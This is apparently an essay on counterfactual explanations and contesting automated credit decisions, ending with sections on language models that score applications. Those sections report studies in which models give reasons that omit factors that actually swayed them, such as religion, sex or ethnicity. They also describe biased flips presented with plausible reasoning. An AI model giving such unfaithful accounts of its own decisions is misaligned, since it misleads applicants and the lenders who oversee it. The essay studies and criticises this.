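The lender usually picks which change to mention, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. A lender that wants few complaints could name income, which the applicant is unlikely to dispute, and leave out the missed payment. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call this risk "explanation hacking". They argue that applicants should be free to rely on any counterfactual that exposes an improper ground, even if a distance measure ranks another change as smaller.

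### Does the advice still work after the model changes?

Researchers distinguish contestability from recourse, which means getting a better result next time. Recourse takes time, and a lender may retrain its model while a rejected applicant is still paying off debt to qualify for a loan.

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how much advice still works when the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated advice for people whom the networks had classed unfavourably. They then checked that advice on 200 altered versions of each network, which had new training data, a new random seed, a different structure or slightly shifted weights. The table gives the results for HELOC, a dataset on home equity credit lines. Distance is the average change per feature, mostly in MADs.

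| Method | Advice that still worked | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case with a good result | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS, designed for small shifts in the weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE, which checks advice on 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The original method failed almost half the time, although the altered networks gave different results from the originals on only about 1% to 5% of test cases, depending on the type of change. Its advice is fragile because it is based on the smallest change that works, which puts people just past the threshold. RobX's advice was reliable but required more than twice as much change.

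APΔS seems to combine both advantages on HELOC, but it did not do as well on every dataset. On breast tumour data, only 58.5% of its advice remained valid, and only 11% when the researchers retrained the model with a new random seed. The benchmark also allowed every feature to change, so some of the advice that remained valid may have been impossible to follow. A lender should run this test on its own model with its own limits on which features can change.

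In the running example, suppose the lender raises its threshold to 52 while the applicant is repaying. If the applicant reduces the debt to 15, the score is 50 and the lender refuses again. Reducing it to 12 brings the score to 53, which is enough, but the applicant has to repay 8 thousand instead of 5.

A single safety margin may not be enough if the model keeps changing. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) simulated models that learn continuously from slowly changing data, and even advice designed to be robust lost its validity. Repeatedly adjusting the advice kept about 99% of it valid at the end of the simulation. That helps a company keep its records current, but it is a problem for an applicant who has nearly reached a debt of 15 and is then given a new target of 12. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for six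 months, provided nothing else about the applicant gets worse.

Missing inputs also cause advice to fail. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), the median validity of advice with one input missing was 0.856 for robust methods and 0.713 for others. With three missing, it was 0.703 for robust methods and 0.589 for others.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that advises rejected programmers to be more active on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of them fake the activity with a tool, so activity no longer indicates skill and the retrained model no longer rewards it. Advice to get a master's degree would be more likely to stay valid because the degree teaches people something. Similarly, if many borrowers reached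 a debt of 15 by moving loans to relatives, the lender's next model might stop rewarding that figure. König and colleagues found that ordinary counterfactuals often failed in this way, while advice aimed at real improvement stayed valid in a wide range of simulated settings. To give such advice, a lender must know what causes people to repay, which a scoring model does not show.

### What an odd explanation proves

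Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define two ways a decision can be wrong in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A decision is normatively wrong if it misjudges the outcome, for instance by refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. It is epistemically wrong if the person's true data, judged correctly, would have put them on the other side of the lender's own threshold.

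People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision, that a higher income should never hurt, and that certain facts should settle a case. For each of these expectations, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if it is correct and an explanation conflicts with it, the model has made an error somewhere near the applicant. Their counterexamples show that this error need not affect the decision about the applicant.

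Suppose a feature x equals a person's true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone with x above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

- A person at 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and a refusal. A counterfactual shows that someone at 0.26 would get 52% and an approval. Two such similar people should get the same decision, so there is an error, but it is the approval at 0.26. The refusal is correct.
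- A person at 0.6 gets an estimate of 80% and an approval. LIME shows that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction. Yet every decision within 0.1 of this person is correct, so the conflict reveals a wrong estimate and no wrong decision.
- A person at 0.55 also gets an approval. The Anchors method returns the rule that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets one, which wrongly includes people below 0.5. This person's approval is still correct.

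They also found that a decision tree rejected an applicant in the German Credit data who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more should not improve an applicant's chances, but the reversal alone doesn't show whether the rejection or the hypothetical approval is wrong. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, and it classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. Such reversals should be rarer in a carefully built model.

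The theorems concern what it takes to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote note that triggering a review takes weaker evidence, and they count a decision as contestable if the person can provide that evidence. The applicant who needed to ask for 38 more could surely do so.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence, each with its own theorem.

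Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. If the model is sound and the person proves that their true data would have led to another decision, the original decision was wrong. The refused applicant can prove this with a bank statement that shows an on-time payment, which corrects their score to 50.

An applicant can also contest a decision on the ground that equally good models disagree about it. Suppose the lender trains 20 models by the same process, and 14 refuse the applicant while 6 approve. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70% are. The process therefore has at least a 30% chance of producing a model that gets this applicant wrong. This supports a review better than a reversal, because the figure describes the process before the lender picks a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong.

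The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. According to the theorem, ideal models make no more errors on average when they use more information, but its proof works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 94% of a group would repay and a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all, so 6% of its decisions are wrong. New information splits the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 100% and 88%. The lender now refuses the second half, and 44% of all its decisions are wrong. It may still be better off, because a high threshold implies that defaults cost it far more than lost customers. Applicants should be able to submit new evidence, but using more data will not always reduce a lender's wrong refusals.

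### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

| Error | In the running example | What a counterfactual can show | What the applicant still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The register lists an on-time payment as missed | That a clean record would have brought approval | Proof of payment |
| Wrong model | The joint 10-point deduction comes from a leak in the training data | That the score jumps when debt falls to 15 | Repayment data, which only the lender has |
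| Wrong rule | One late payment can cost 15 points | That this payment cost the applicant the loan | An argument that the rule is unfair or illegal |

When a decision is based on wrong data, a counterfactual helps only if it happens to include the wrong entry. If the letter mentions only an income of 45, the applicant has no reason to look for an error in the payment history. Huang and Grote therefore recommend asking people directly to confirm their records.

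A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual explanation that names his diet gives him a good objection, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

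Discrimination cases require still more. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest this, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness explained the result and was irrelevant to the work. Because an applicant may face discrimination only for a combination of traits, a full check has to cover every combination, which for ten protected traits would take 1,023 counterfactuals.

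Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The refused applicant could enter a clean payment record and see the score rise to 50. The number of questions is limited because many answers together could reveal the model or other people's data. Case workers cost money and the proposal is untested, but it lets the applicant, rather than the lender, choose the counterfactual.

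### Are technical explanations a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski argues that technical explanations in credit scoring create a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply with transparency rules but consumers get nothing they can use. Explanation tools serve developers, and their output seems strange to other people. In Górski's earlier research, lawyers saw text with highlights on the passages that most influenced a model, and they were unsure how to interpret the highlights. Górski therefore wants lenders to instead give a justification that consists of facts, rules and argument.

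An explanation can help a person contest a decision by exposing wrong data and getting a human to look at the file. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "With no missed payment, we would have approved your loan." The applicant needs no mathematics to understand this, and if they paid on time, they know what to dispute and that the dispute is worth the trouble. This fits the CJEU's view that people need an explanation to contest a decision.

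A justification does not show which facts changed the outcome, even if, as Górski could answer, it would also state the missed payment because it includes the facts of the case. If the register contained three errors, the applicant would need the counterfactual to know which correction would have led to approval. A justification also needs a faithful explanation behind it, as the neighbourhood filter example showed.

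The charge of fiction is fair for a letter that lists SHAP values or names a change nobody can make, but not for one that shows the applicant's data, identifies the entries that decided the case and explains how to reach a reviewer. Górski is right that such a letter is not enough when the rule itself is wrong. An applicant who thinks that 15 points is too harsh for one late payment needs the lender's reasons for the rule, which no counterfactual contains.

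### How to test a letter with people

The lender can test this by planting errors. Each test reader receives the personal papers of an invented applicant, including a bank statement that shows an on-time payment, and a refusal based on a record that lists the payment as missed. The lender randomly assigns readers to different letters:

1. the main reasons only
2. the reasons and a counterfactual about income
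3. the reasons and a counterfactual about the missed payment
4. the reasons and a copy of the data
5. the reasons, the data and the counterfactual about the missed payment

Every reader then decides whether to object and, if so, writes the objection. A valid objection identifies the incorrect entry, cites the bank statement and asks for a correction. Loan officers who do not know which letter the reader received judge whether they would reopen the case. Researchers can run separate rounds with a deliberately wrong model or rule, though readers will probably succeed much less often in those.

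Some readers in the test should get a file without errors, for comparison. If 70% object when their file contains an error and 50% object when it doesn't, the letter mostly encourages people to complain rather than helping them spot errors.

The lender required at least eight of ten test readers to find the wrong payment. With only ten readers, a letter that works for 60% of people would pass about 17% of the time. To reliably distinguish a letter that works for 60% of readers from one that works for 75%, the lender needs to test each letter on about 150 readers.

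### Studies that come near this design

Like this design, the planted-bug experiments by Adebayo and colleagues measured whether explanations led people to reject something the researchers knew to be faulty. But the participants rated whole models and were not asked to object to a particular decision. Górski's earlier research with lawyers examined whether people can understand an explanation, which is only the first step towards a valid objection.

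Confidence can rise without any such success. The fraud analysts studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues said more often that they were sure of their decisions when they saw explanations, but they were no more accurate. Similarly, a refused applicant could be satisfied with a clear, polite letter about income and never notice that the payment record was wrong.

A lender that also wants to measure satisfaction should ask about it after readers have decided whether to object, so that the question does not influence that decision. The lender should send the letter that helps more people find the incorrect payment, even if another letter pleases more people.

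## When a language model makes the decision

Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its formula with a large language model that reads the whole application: the applicant's letter, a bank summary and a credit report. The lender sends the text to the model's supplier and gets back a score from 0 to 100 and a short written reason for it.

Many of the earlier methods don't work when a language model makes the decision. Applications have no fixed list of features, because one applicant may mention a late payment in March and another may not. The supplier does not share the model's weights or gradients, which rules out TreeSHAP and integrated gradients. The same application can get a different score an hour later, and the lender pays for every extra query. American banks also have less guidance, since SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

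### Removing documents, sentences or word pieces

The lender can still use leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion. The lender deletes one part of the application, runs the model again and records the change in the score. Suppose the three documents contain 25 sentences, which the model splits into 650 word pieces, or tokens.

| Part removed | Extra calls | What the lender might learn | Weakness |
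|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 3 | The credit report mattered most | It doesn't show which entry mattered |
| Sentence | 25 | The sentence about a missed payment in March mattered most | A sentence can contain several facts |
| Word piece | 650 | "Miss" mattered most | Fragments mean little to a reader, and deleting them leaves broken text |

Sentences are usually the best unit for an explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. An applicant can also check a sentence against their own records. For more detail, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with sentences and then divides only the most influential ones. If scoring 25 sentences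 takes 25 calls to the model, splitting three of them into 26 word pieces each would add 78. The total would be 103 calls, compared with 650 for scoring every word piece.

The lender can test how a better income would have changed the score by replacing the applicant's figure with reference A's income of 40. Deleting the sentence that states the income would not show this, because the model may count the omission against the applicant.

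Repetition can also make a relevant fact appear irrelevant. If both the letter and the credit report mention the missed payment, deleting either mention may leave the score unchanged. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this effect with questions about long documents. When a fact appeared in two places, 76–94% of correct answers stayed correct after one of the two was masked. The lender should therefore change every mention of a fact at once.

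### Scores that vary between runs

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had several models score 572 CVs seven times each. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. On average, a run left out 30% of the CVs on the model's usual shortlists of five. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.4 points and 18%.

If the lender's model varied as much as GPT-6 Luna, a single comparison could easily miss a sentence that changes the result by 5 points. The lender would need to run each version about 34 times to reduce the standard error of a difference to one point. Testing 25 sentences this way would take 884 calls, including runs of the original, and testing word pieces would take 22,134. At one cent per call, explaining one refusal would cost about $9 by sentence or $221 by word piece.

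A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation in its answers but does not eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two models acting as judges at temperature zero still had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% when they repeated the same task.

When scores vary between runs, Shapley values may also no longer add up to the whole gap. Each mixed version of an application ends one step and starts the next, so the model may score it twice. If it scores 61 the first time and 58 the second, the contributions in that order miss the total by 3 points. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that storing and reusing each version's score restores the sum, although this hides how much the scores vary. The lender can reduce the noise by averaging several runs of each version and storing the average.

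Estimating Shapley values takes many model calls even for short inputs. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 calls for a single loan with 21 features.

### Does a stable explanation satisfy the law?

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the software company Workday compared two older encoder models, which are designed to classify text, with four larger decoder models, which generate it. The models classified 200 texts from each of three public datasets of film reviews and news articles. The researchers then altered each text in 18 ways, by swapping or deleting letters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting or reordering words, and translating the text into German and back.

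They ranked the words by leave-one-out before and after each change. The third column shows how often the top word changed, and the fourth shows how often the model kept its classification.

| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Classification unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 96.1% |
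| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 98.5% |

The encoders averaged 0.470 and the decoders 0.125. Deleting words made the biggest difference, changing the top word in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders. Synonyms and translation changed it in only 2–3% of cases for either type.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that size may explain the gap better than design, because the decoders were at least 50 times as large as the encoders. Their measure may also favour very confident models. If deleting any single word leaves the model's confidence unchanged, all the words tie for most important, and a fixed rule picks one, such as the leftmost. The rule would pick the leftmost word again after a typo, so the test would count an uninformative explanation as stable.

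Zhang and colleagues go too far when they advise organisations that face audits to prefer decoders, on the grounds that the AI Act requires "consistent and auditable" explanations. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 limits how much an explanation may vary, and a highlighted word would not explain the system's role in a decision, however stable it was. They also warn that a model can be "stably misleading". A typo that changed the decision would matter more to an applicant than one that changed only the highlighted word, and the encoders were better at keeping the decision the same.

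### Reasons the model writes about itself

Asking a language model to explain its decision takes almost no effort. Researchers test the explanation by changing one factor in the input and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

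The lender could change the missed payment to an on-time one. If this turned the refusal into an approval and neither reason mentioned payments, the explanation would be incomplete. If the model cited the payment but the decision stayed the same, the lender would have to check the score before calling the reason unsound, because the missed payment might have lowered the score by 5 points without changing the decision.

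Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this kind of test on seven models from 2025, with tasks in hiring, university admissions and lending. The lending task used 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested factors to test and wrote two versions of each application. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. The table shows the main results for loans.

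| Factor that the reasons mostly left out | Models affected | Rise in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

One pair differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

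These results show that, across thousands of cases, the reasons leave out something that matters, but they do not prove that any particular reason is false. The model answered each version only once, and some decisions would have flipped on a rerun of the same version. Suppose 60 decisions in 1,000 pairs flip in favour of the minority religion and 23 flip against it. The difference is 3.7 points, but about 46 of the 83 flips (23 in each direction) could be chance, and in those cases a reason that ignored religion would have left nothing out.

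Credit data provide weaker evidence of the same problem. When AlMarri and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B how the debt-to-income ratio affects repayment, its answer was that the effect is negative. But its Shapley values showed that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. However, the question was about the feature in general, not a particular loan.

The reasons a language model gives for its own decisions still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help people predict the model's behaviour, but it also describes a clear failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned over $50,000 and cited the person's occupation. It reversed the prediction when the person's race and marital status were changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

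The evidence on counterfactuals that models write about themselves is also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often named a change that altered their decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models suggested either changes far larger than necessary or small ones that often didn't alter the decision. A lender can check a suggested change by making it and running the model again.

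### Why a fluent reason proves little

A language model writes a reason the way it writes any other text, by adding words that are likely to come next. "Your debt is high for your income" is a likely sentence after this applicant's refusal, regardless of what affected the score. Someone who had never seen the lender's system could write the same sentence. If the original formula had produced the score, this reason would mislead the applicant by leaving out the missed payment.

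Having the model reason before it decides is only a partial solution. The reasoning can then influence the decision, but it may leave out other factors that also influenced it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under one name and rejected it under another, with plausible reasoning both times.

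A lender also cannot judge a reason's faithfulness by how convincing it sounds. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, one prompting method brought the models' counterfactuals closer to human judgement but made them less faithful.

### Extracting facts and letting a rule decide

The lender can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to find facts. In one call per application, the model reads the text and returns an income of 30, a debt of 20 and one missed payment. The original formula then calculates the score of 35 and provides exact attributions and counterfactuals without further calls. The lender can also ask the applicant to confirm the three figures before it decides.

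The main risk is a wrong or missing fact. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) used a language model to list the facts that explanations cited. In 2% to 8% of the explanations, the model missed a fact that was stated word for word. At a similar rate, a lender with 10,000 applications a year would have 200 to 800 with a fact missing.

The model should extract figures rather than assign ratings. In the CV study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the models only rated seven criteria, such as seniority, and a fixed formula calculated the score. The results still varied between runs because the ratings varied. A fixed rule also ignores facts it has no field for, so applicants need a way to submit other evidence.

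Even when exact rules make the decision, a language model that writes the refusal letter can make the explanation misleading. Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals made under exact rules, including American rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets, so the family could reduce them, apply again and be refused because of the home.

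The study counted an explanation as successful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters succeeded in 23% to 70% of cases, and leading commercial models in 92% to 99%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

The models did worse at giving specific advice. When three of the smaller ones had to say what the person should change, following their advice exactly worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. When the same models received every reason from the rule, their explanations met the study's looser standard in 95% of cases on average. The lender should therefore calculate the reasons from its formula and use the model only to reword them.

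### Requiring cited passages

The lender can require the model to quote the source passage for each fact. Ordinary software then checks that the passage appears in the application and contains the figure. This needs slightly more output but no extra call to the model, and it catches invented facts. It doesn't catch a real passage that the model misread, such as one about a debt that belongs to the applicant's brother.

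A model also cannot quote from an application to show that something is missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The lender should search the whole application before accepting that something is missing.

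A passage that supports a decision need not have caused it. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds relevant passages for decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text. The tool adds only 2–7% to the response time but needs access to the model's internal attention values. It can find the evidence for the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. Such a passage would help a loan officer check a refusal, but a letter that gave it as the reason for the refusal would be false.

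### Testing decisions with controlled changes

If the language model makes the decision, the lender can test whether a missed payment affected it by changing the missed payment to an on-time one wherever the application mentions it, then running each version 30 times. Suppose the model refuses the original 27 times and the changed version 4 times. The lender then has good evidence that the payment mattered, regardless of the explanation the model generated. The model also approved the original application in 3 of the 30 runs, which is a reason to base decisions on an average score across runs.

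Finding small differences between groups takes many more calls. Testing one factor on all 2,500 loan applications, as in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, takes 5,000 calls per model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of job applications per model to test for racial bias.

The auditor also has to measure how much results vary when the input stays the same. In tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's original shortlists dropped out in ordinary reruns. When the researchers added a statement of White ethnicity to the CVs, 39% dropped out, and with a statement of Asian ethnicity, half did. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The dropout rate for the Asian group is therefore not enough to show severe discrimination, though the same variation could hide a small bias.

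Controlled changes can fail in two other ways. An edit may alter more than intended, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors after checking for this problem. The test also covers only the factors somebody thought to include.

Controlled changes are easier to interpret when the model only extracts facts. Swapping the applicant's name should not change the extracted income, debt or missed payments, so any difference is an error that the lender can check against the text.
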